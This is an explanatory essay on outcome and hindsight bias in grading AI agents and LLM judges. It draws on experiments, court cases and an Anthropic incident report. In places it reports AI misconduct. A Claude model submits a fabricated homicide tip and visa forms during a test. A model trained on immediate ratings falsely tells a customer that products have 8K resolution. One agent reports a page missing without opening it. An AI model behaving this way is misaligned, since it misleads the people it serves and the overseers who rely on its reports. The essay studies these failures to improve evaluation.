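A reported success or failure may also influence a judge the way an earlier score does. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that a judge that can see a previous score no longer scores independently. In its test of remedies, on one model and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. This evidence is indirect, since an outcome isn't a score, but it gives little reason to expect a warning about outcomes to be enough.

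### Learning the wrong lesson from bad luck

Outcome bias can do lasting damage when an agent grades its own work and saves the verdict. In ReasoningBank, a published method for improving agents, a model reads the record of a finished run and writes a lesson for future runs. The model's instructions depend on whether the run succeeded. After a failure, it is told to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes that something about the run was wrong.

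Nakayashiki tested what happens when the failure is only bad luck. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same and did the same job, but one was more reliable. In a sample task, a log showed the first tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the second in 145 of 240 (60%). One more failure would lower the first tool's rate by less than half a percentage point, so a sensible agent would keep using it.

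For each task, Nakayashiki wrote four versions of a previous run. The agent had chosen either the better or the worse tool, and the run had either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. The same model then played two roles:

- **Writer:** It read one of the runs and wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instruction.
- **Reader:** In a new session, it saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run.

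The note was either the lesson or a comparison text, such as a true but irrelevant fact. All readers of a given task had the same log, so the lesson gave them no new information about the tools. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers under a protocol that Nakayashiki published before the experiment began.

After a chance failure of the better tool, readers given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Readers who knew about the failure but had an irrelevant note instead did so 0.4% of the time. The rate was also 0.4% with a lesson written from a successful run. When readers had the misleading lesson but believed the previous run had succeeded, the rate was 0.2%, so the error came from the lesson and the reported failure together.

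Good luck had no such effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, readers chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the wording of the two instructions may explain the difference, since only the failure instruction includes a question about what to change. The log also contains evidence against keeping the worse tool.

Some of the switches may not have been mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, meaning that one failure didn't make another more likely. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. A reader who isn't told that failures are independent could reasonably suspect that a tool that has just failed is still broken, so 4.2 points is the better estimate of plain error.

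The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the runs used for the main comparison. In one of its lessons, Opus described a failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, which passed only one of the study's two statistical tests. The other six models account for most of the average effect.

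Nakayashiki tried two revised instructions for the writer. One added a note to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single neutral one, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

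| Model | Original lesson | Lesson with the added note | Lesson from the neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
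| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The added note states the right standard almost exactly, yet it removed only about a third of the errors. The neutral instruction did better on average but barely helped Mistral. Its improvement could have come from the neutral wording or from the added option to recommend no change.

The experiment's failures were all due to chance, and that favors any instruction that makes a writer less willing to recommend changes. If a tool had really broken, the agent should have switched tools, and either revision might have made it slower to switch. The experiment also covered only one lesson, read once. An agent that collects hundreds of lessons could be better or worse off, depending on whether the lucky and unlucky runs cancel out.

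The model reading the lesson may be partly at fault. In the examples Nakayashiki printed, the lesson advised switching tools after an error during a run, and the model applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. The lessons misled both Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, but these models don't simply obey whatever is in memory. When the saved note was a bare order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 answers. A developer who tested these models only with planted orders would have concluded that their memory was safe.

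### When the grader's knowledge is out of date

A grader can also have less information than the agent did. Suppose an agent had correctly reported the capture of Nicolás Maduro on the morning it happened, and a model relying on its training data had graded the answer. The grader might have marked it wrong, just as ChatGPT denied the event when Wired asked about it.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied a similar problem using internet standards, which newer documents often replace. They chose 48 replacements from the official index and wrote answers that cited the old document after its replacement had come out. A judge had to notice that the citation was out of date. It could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some conditions, a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

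The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as current. The table shows how many of these errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the extra information, though the study doesn't establish why. When the researchers later let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, while the others rarely or never did. Some of Gemini's misses may have come from the limited replies it was originally allowed. Changing the record's line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When the researchers warned the judges that the record was incomplete, or labeled it as an unverified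 note, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, but Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13. With either change, the judges also went back to raising more false alarms about documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

Shah and colleagues also checked for the opposite mistake, which is closer to hindsight bias. They kept the same citation but moved the question's date to before the replacement existed, so the old document was the right one to cite. The four judges accepted nearly all of these answers. In an earlier pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters had rejected almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have seemed excellent at catching outdated sources if the test had included only outdated ones.

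In these experiments the outdated information was in a record, and a judge might treat its own outdated memory differently. Shah and colleagues cite other work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so judges don't always follow what an evaluator gives them. For recent events, it is safer to supply dated sources, state the date on which the answer had to be correct, and test the judge on answers that were correct on that date but would be wrong now.

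### Hiding the outcome

The most direct remedy for outcome bias is to remove the outcome from what the grader reads. The evaluator has to check the whole case file, because later notes, error messages and the title of an incident report can all reveal what happened. The choice of cases can reveal it too. If a hospital reviews only the cases that went badly, a grader can assume that each one did, so the evaluator should mix in cases that went well. A model judge may also have been trained on text that reports the outcome of a public event.

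Telling a grader to ignore the outcome is easier than removing it, but it can fail. Christian and Mazor (2026) show why in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They tested race and gender instead of outcomes, using 65 yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and one blinded version without those details.

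The researchers measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer to the blinded version. They used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". On this scale, moving from 50% to 79% is a change of about 1.34.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
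| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Read a version without them and judge only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. The instructions partly reduced the average advantage some groups received, but they also changed the answers in unrelated ways, such as making "yes" more likely in general. The large numbers may overstate how many decisions changed. On the log-odds scale, a move from 99% to 99.9% is as large as one from 50% to about 91%, but only the second might affect a real applicant.

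In the last condition in the table, the model was given a clean version of the case after it had already read the original. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which hadn't read the original, and reading its answer. The models mostly accepted the copy's decision, which brought their answers close to the blinded ones. They sometimes overruled the copy, but this at least left a record that they had seen the blinded answer and chosen differently.

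The method was less reliable when the model decided when to use the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its questions to the copy, but a third of them still contained "he" or "she". An evaluator who wants blinded grades should therefore prepare the clean version and start the new session instead of leaving this to the judge.

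The same procedure should work for outcomes, because a copy that never received the outcome can use it only if it can guess or remember it. It also lets an evaluator measure the effect on a single case:

Outcome effect = grade with the outcome − blinded grade

If an AI judge gives a treatment decision 4 out of 10 after reading that the patient died, and copies that weren't told the outcome give it 7 on average, the outcome lowered the grade by 3 points. The evaluator needs several runs with and without the outcome, since a model's grades vary by chance. Even then, a gap doesn't always prove bias, because a death can be fair evidence about something missing from the file.

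### Grading the decision and the use of later evidence separately

A fully blinded grader may miss a danger that the outcome would have pointed to. A reviewer who knows that a patient had heart disease will look for the early signs and check whether anyone followed them up. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this benefit in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* by telling the grader the final diagnosis but hiding other later information.

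They replayed 300 medical cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the test results available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, then graded the decisions in two passes:

- **Clinical pass:** The judge knew the final diagnosis but not the later results or what the doctors did next. It rated whether each decision was medically defensible and how much harm it could have caused.
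- **Integrity pass:** The judge saw the later results but didn't rate the quality of care. It looked only for invented facts and for claims that relied on evidence from after the decision.

Because the passes are separate, the later test results can't influence the clinical rating, but the diagnosis still can. To limit this influence, the judge in the clinical pass was instructed to use only the evidence from that stage, accept reasonable alternatives, and not penalize a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. The judge could rate harm as moderate or severe only if there was a believable way this patient could have been hurt.

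People with clinical backgrounds graded a sample of the cases by the same rules, and senior physicians settled their largest disagreements. They found that many runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision with the potential for moderate or severe harm. The share was 55.2% for cases from a Chinese hospital, 76.2% for a US hospital database and 39.6% for a set of teaching cases. The most common fault was failing to do something urgent. A grader who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed these decisions.

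Chen and colleagues also gave the systems the patient's complete test results at every stage, but still asked them to decide as of that stage. The table compares two ways of scoring the intermediate decisions in the Chinese hospital cases. The figures come from the LLM judge.

| Evidence the system received | Named the final diagnosis | Defensible on the evidence at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Only results available by then | 87.4% | 69.7% |
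| The complete results | 90.9% | 41.9% |

When the systems had the complete results, they scored slightly better against the final diagnosis but far worse against what anyone could have known at the time. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, ordered fewer immediate tests and more treatments when a patient was admitted, as if the test results were already in.

The integrity pass found that 51.2% of the decisions made with complete results explicitly relied on evidence from the future. A simpler check supports this figure. Each piece of evidence had a random four-character code, and 52.8% of the decisions cited the code of a result that didn't exist yet. Evaluators could use this check in almost any staged test because it needs no judgment from a model, but it catches only the future evidence that a system cites. The researchers had given the systems those results, so the high rate is more the fault of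 the test design than of the systems.

The clinical pass was much less dependable. The LLM judge rated 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, while the human graders rated 23.5% that way. Agreement between the judge and the human graders on which decisions were unsafe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders also disagreed with each other. In a pilot, ten of them rated the same 50 errors for potential harm and scored only 0.16 on a similar measure of agreement.

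The experiment can't establish that hindsight caused the judge's severity, because the human graders also knew the final diagnosis. Any hindsight bias they shared with the judge wouldn't appear in the comparison. The researchers didn't report ratings from graders who were unaware of the diagnosis, which would have shown how well the instructions worked. An evaluator could add a round of clinical grading without the diagnosis and compare the two sets of ratings. If only the informed grader identified a danger, the evaluator would then need to check whether the evidence available at the time pointed to it.

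### Comparing each choice with the best one available

In some settings, a grader can avoid judgment calls by calculating the best choice from the information the agent had. Nakayashiki could do this because the log gave each tool's success rate. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) did it for five small games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker.

In a card game where players can't see each other's cards, a good decision can easily lose. Suppose the deck has three cards and a player holds the middle one. The opponent bets, and the player can pay $1 to compete for the $3 already in the pot. If the betting implies a 10% chance that the opponent has the lowest card, paying is worth 0.1 × $3 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.60 on average, while folding costs nothing more. If the player pays, the grader can record a 60-cent mistake before anyone turns over the cards.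 That grade stays the same even if the player wins, as will happen one time in ten.

Kingston and colleagues used a standard algorithm to compute a nearly optimal strategy for each game, then compared every decision by three language models with that strategy. In a separate session, each model gave a probability for each hand the opponent might hold. The researchers could therefore check whether a model's belief was right and whether its move made sense given that belief. They measured the error in a belief as half the sum of the differences between its probabilities and the correct ones. If a model gives two cards equal probabilities when the true chances are 75% and 25%, the error is (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25.

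The models' average errors were between 0.250 and 0.288. Their moves were the best response to their own stated beliefs only 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the near-optimal strategy varied its moves with the situation, the model made the same move whenever it had the same options. Such a player could still win a fair number of hands, so a grader couldn't detect the problem from its results alone.

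These were small models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and the results partly depended on their settings. When the researchers added a little randomness to the models' choices, the number of combinations with completely fixed play fell from 16 to 5 of the 46 they could assess. The comparison between beliefs and moves is also uncertain because they came from separate sessions. A model may have acted on a belief it didn't state.

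Most real decisions don't have fixed rules and known odds, so a grader has to use a rougher reference, such as a prediction market's price on the day of the decision or a checklist that physicians wrote before seeing the agent's answer. Even an exact calculation can use the wrong information. The reference strategy in these games assumes a skilled opponent who bets selectively, but one of the test opponents bet with every card. That opponent's bet reveals nothing about the cards, so the player with the middle card has a 50% chance of winning, and paying $1 is worth 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 on average. An agent that had learned this from earlier hands would be right to pay more often than the reference strategy does, and a grader who ignored those hands would mark its good decisions as mistakes.

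## What should an agent be held to have known, and when should outcomes count?

A grader who ignores the outcome still has to decide which other facts to count. A good poker decision can look bad if the grader leaves out the opponent's earlier bets. A reasonable decision can look careless if the grader counts a file the agent never opened or a fact only its operator knew.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server and tells it that one large folder is no longer in use. A log on the server, which the agent could read in a second, shows that the payroll program opens the folder every night. The company's engineers also know that the backups stopped working last week, but nobody has told the agent. It deletes the folder, and the payroll data are gone. An evaluator could judge the deletion by any of three standards:

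| Standard | What counts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had in view | The request | The agent's reasoning |
| What it could have found at reasonable cost | The request and the log | The agent's diligence |
| What its developer or operator knew | The request, the log and the broken backups | The people who set up the task |

The agent did what a sensible assistant would do with the information it had in view. It made a mistake if we also count what it could have found, because checking the log would have stopped it. The engineers made a mistake too, by letting an agent delete files they knew could not be restored. All three judgments can be true at once, and each calls for a different fix.

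The agent's information set includes whatever its tools could return with reasonable effort, so it includes the log. Without the effort limit, an agent would be expected to read every file on a server before each step, which nobody would want. The agent's tools could not have returned what the engineers knew about the backups, so that knowledge can't count against the agent.

The information an agent had is also different from what it believed. After reviewing several security incidents, Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

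### Could Morgan have known?

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests agents on what particular people could have known on particular dates. It uses a simulated company with 72 people, nine software systems and 60 days of recorded events. In a typical question, the agent has to say whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by March 5 that a customer, Acme, was at risk of leaving. A report from March 12 lists Acme as a risk. An agent that answers "yes" because of that report has used evidence from a week after the cutoff, even if Acme was already unhappy on March 5.

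The grading software has the date of every document and a list of the systems that each job role can open. It gives one score for the answer and another for the path, meaning the documents the agent searched for, opened and cited. For questions like the one about Morgan, the answer counts for 40% and the path for 60%. The software then reduces the total according to v, the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the limits on dates and access:

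Final score = (0.4 × answer score + 0.6 × path score) × (1 − v)²

An agent with the right answer (scored as 1), a path score of 0.8 and a violation rate of 25% would get 0.88 × 0.5625 = 0.495.

One question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between Jax and Morgan. The only record was a meeting transcript that her role didn't allow her to open. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly answered "yes". It found that Patty had attended a meeting with both of them and concluded that she had access to the transcripts, but attending a meeting doesn't give someone that access.

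However, permission is only a rough guide to what a person knows. If Patty had sat in on the design discussion, she would have known about it without any transcript, and colleagues also tell each other things. The method suits AI agents better because software can record most of what reaches them, though Flynt notes that the record of tool calls misses information that someone put in the prompt beforehand.

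Other GroundEval questions test whether an agent looked before it reported that something hadn't happened. The agent may answer "no" only after checking the places where evidence should be. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that a page didn't exist without ever opening it, though the page was one of eleven items it was supposed to check. Two LLM judges scored the answer 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1, but they had seen only the question and the answer, so they couldn't check the search. The example is better evidence that graders need the agent's log than that models are bad graders.

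The overall scores are hard to interpret. On 30 questions about what people could have known, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers scored 0.214 with access to the company's documents and 0.200 without it. The answer to half of these questions was "yes", so random guessing should get about half right. Either the model did much worse than chance or the score depends on more than whether the yes or no was correct.

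### When skipping a check is a mistake

How much an agent should look up depends on the cost of looking and on what could go wrong. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, with a 5% chance of being unsafe. Acting at once is worth this much on average:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

That is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But suppose the agent can also run a check that costs 1 and always reveals whether the action is safe. It then acts only when the action is safe:

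0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

Skipping the check therefore leaves the agent 4 worse off on average, so it is a mistake even when all goes well. All goes well nineteen times in twenty, and the agent then ends up 1 better off than if it had checked. A grader who saw only the results would usually conclude that checking is a waste.

A perfect check is better than acting at once whenever:

chance that the action is unsafe × loss > cost of the check

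In the example, 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 1. The check would be worth making at any risk above 1%, so the grader doesn't need a precise estimate. A grader who, with hindsight, puts the risk at 20% will reach the same verdict as one who puts it at 5%. But if the evidence at the time supported a risk of only 0.5%, the agent was right to go ahead without checking, even if the action turned out to be unsafe. Even an imperfect check is worth making if it never raises a false alarm and catches more than a fifth of the unsafe actions, since 0.2 × 5 = 1.

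Hindsight can still distort this calculation, because the reviewer knows which check would have worked. Suppose there are 20 possible checks, each costing 1, and only one would reveal the danger. After an accident, a reviewer can point to that check and say it would have cost only 1. Beforehand, a check chosen at random would have saved an average of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, less than its cost, and running all 20 would have cost four times the expected loss of 5. Ling's medical experiment, in which a model chose far better evidence once it had read the whole record, shows how large the advantage of hindsight can be. A fair reviewer has to ask which checks looked promising at the time.

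ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. Its training data couldn't have covered the raid, but the denial still counts against the system because a single web search is an obvious and easy way to check a question about the morning's news.

### How courts draw the line

Courts also have to decide what someone should have known. In negligence cases, they ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and taken a precaution. *Roe v. Minister of Health*, an English case from 1954, concerned two men who became paralyzed after spinal anesthetics in 1947. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules of anesthetic through cracks too fine to see. Doctors didn't generally know of this danger in 1947, so the court found no negligence. Lord Denning, one of the judges, warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

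A person can also be at fault for lacking information. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had each lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The owner was more at fault than the captains. Similarly, a company that told an agent to act on current events but gave it no way to look them up would be more at fault than the agent.

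Hand later expressed the test for negligence as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Someone should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is the same comparison as in the checking example.

US courts judge police use of force by a test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried into a shop, saw a long line and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, and he suffered injuries that included a broken foot. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must take the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene" and allow for split-second decisions. It left a lower court to decide whether the force had been reasonable.

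This test excludes facts that came out later, but officers are still responsible for information they ignored at the time. Graham's friend had told the first officer about the insulin reaction, and Graham had asked the others to look in his wallet for a card about his diabetes. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court also rejected a rule that had limited some courts to the moment of the threat. Judges must also consider the events leading up to it. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI agent needs the whole log, since the decisive warning may have appeared an hour before the harmful action.

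Company directors get more latitude. Under the business judgment rule, US courts generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, without a conflict of interest and after informing themselves. The last condition decided *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The price was well above the shares' market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in not finding out what the company was worth.

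The negligence test seems the best fit for most AI agents. Making allowance for split-second decisions makes less sense for software that can read a log in a second and has no deadline. Directors get latitude partly because fear of lawsuits would make them too cautious, and a bad grade doesn't affect a model in the same way. But if developers use the grades in training, overly harsh ones could still produce an agent that checks so much that it fails to finish its tasks.

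### Central bankers and their figures

Even a diligent decision-maker can use only the figures that exist. Economists often judge a central bank's past decisions with the Taylor rule, which calculates an interest rate from inflation and the output gap. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation, as a percentage. In its original form, the rule is:

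Interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Suppose inflation is 4% and officials estimate the gap at −3%. The rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 5.5%. If statisticians later revise the gap to zero, the same rule gives 7%. A historian using the revised figures would find that officials who chose 5.5% had set rates 1.5 points too low, even though they had followed the rule exactly.

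In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) reconstructed the data the US Federal Reserve had when it made decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He found that the interest rates a monetary policy rule recommended using those data differed considerably from the rates it recommended using revised data. He also found that formulas fitted to the revised data gave a misleading account of how officials had behaved.

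Using the original figures doesn't excuse every error. Officials knew that statisticians revise such estimates, often by a lot, so a grader can fairly ask whether the officials allowed for this. In the example, an official who treated −3% as certain was right to use that figure but too confident in it.

### When outcomes are fair evidence

An evaluator who ignored results entirely would lose useful evidence. Suppose one agent in ten is careless. Careless agents cause an accident in 5% of their tasks and careful ones in 1%. After an accident, the chance that the agent responsible is careless is:

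(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 36%

The accident has raised the chance that the agent was careless from 10% to 36%. That is a good reason to check the log but not enough for a verdict, since careful agents cause almost two thirds of the accidents.

Over many decisions, luck tends to average out. Results have the further advantage that they don't depend on a grader's opinion of what was reasonable, and an agent can't improve them by writing a persuasive explanation. But the number of decisions required is large. To distinguish an agent that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, an evaluator needs about 780 independent decisions:

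((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a success rate of 60%, about 190 decisions would be enough. An agent making five trades a week would take three years to make 780 trades.

Real decisions are seldom independent. Trades made in the same week, for example, tend to succeed or fail together. If the 780 trades came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results within each group, they would provide only as much evidence as 780 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 280 independent trades.

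Outcomes can also mislead when disasters are rare. In the checking example, an agent that never checks has a 36% chance of completing 20 actions without an accident (0.95²⁰), which would give it a better record than an agent that always checked. Over 90 actions, the chance falls to 1%, but few evaluators would want to wait that long when each accident causes a loss of 100. Reading the log would reveal the missing checks on the first day.

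Evaluators can reduce the number of decisions they need by subtracting some of the luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) developed a way to do this for poker in *AIVAT*. Whenever chance intervenes, such as when a new card appears, their method estimates what the player's position is worth after the card and what it would be worth on average over all the cards that could have come:

Luck = value after the card − average value over all possible cards

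Suppose a position is worth $20 on average before a card is dealt and $70 after, so the card brought $50 of luck. If the player goes on to win $60, the adjusted result is $10. AIVAT makes a similar correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Luck defined this way averages zero, so subtracting it doesn't favor either side, even if the value estimates are poor. In a match between people and a program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by 85%, so the evaluators needed about 44 times fewer hands (1 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 44).

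The same subtraction removes the effect of the outcome when applied to the unchecked action. A safe result of 10 includes 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 of luck, and a loss of 100 includes −100 − 4.5 = −104.5. Subtracting the luck leaves 4.5 in both cases, which is the decision's expected value when the agent made it. But the calculation requires the true 5% risk. In poker, the odds can be calculated from the deck, but for most real decisions someone has to estimate them, and hindsight can affect that estimate.

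### Training on simulated consequences

Outcomes may also be useful in training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The raters usually respond straight after the conversation, so they must guess how well the advice will work. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards a model for raising people's expectations. They propose simulating the consequences of the advice before collecting the rating.

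In the main test, a shopping assistant could see a table listing the features and prices of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's real benefit was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest one cost $400 scored 0.8.

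When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the model's response falsely described two products as having the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the model was trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase, satisfaction and real benefit both rose, and its response in the example correctly stated that none of the products had 8K. A study with human participants also favored training on the later ratings.

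This is a good reason to show raters the consequences of a decision, but not to grade the decision by its result. The assistant could see the feature table throughout, so the simulated purchase revealed a false statement rather than bad luck. The method also aims for the highest average benefit across a simulator's possible outcomes, which is close to judging advice by the stakes and the odds.

Luck can still affect individual ratings. For some products the table listed a feature as "not specified", and an assistant that honestly said so could get a poor rating if the product turned out to lack it. Over thousands of examples such cases should largely cancel out if the simulator's odds are about right and the raters don't overreact to bad results, as biased graders may. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator matter less than errors in a customer's expectations, because nothing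 the assistant tells the customer can change the simulator's predictions. That removes the incentive to mislead, but a simulator that underestimated a risk would still train the assistant to underestimate it.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but didn't forbid submitting forms in general.

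On July 18, Claude reached a police tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description and submitted the form, though the website gave no description. Anthropic writes that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change with further analysis.

Based on what Claude could see at the time, the quoted rules allowed it to send a form, but the tip was still a mistake because the page concerned a homicide and Claude made up the knowledge it claimed to have. A reviewer can conclude this without deciding what Claude believed about the form. Claude could also have left the form unsent and lost only one example task.

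Anthropic bears some of the responsibility, because it sent a model to random live pages, where forms are common, and gave it no rule about submitting them. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. It also points out that people give models vague tasks every day, so better instructions in tests wouldn't be enough.

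Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms on a government website "instead of stopping before submission". If the instructions told it to stop there, the case against Claude is simpler, because it had that information when it submitted the forms.

Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials processed none of the 20 incomplete visa applications Claude filed. These facts matter for measuring the harm, but they don't improve the decisions, since sending the tip would have been the same mistake if a detective had spent a week on it.

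The same standards apply to the police's complaint that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was unacceptable. According to press accounts that Bot Mutiny cites, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, so it couldn't have reported it earlier. For the 72 days before then, Anthropic should be judged on whether it could reasonably have monitored its own test closely enough to find the tip. It told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account, and how quickly it acted on what it knew matters only for those last nine or ten days.
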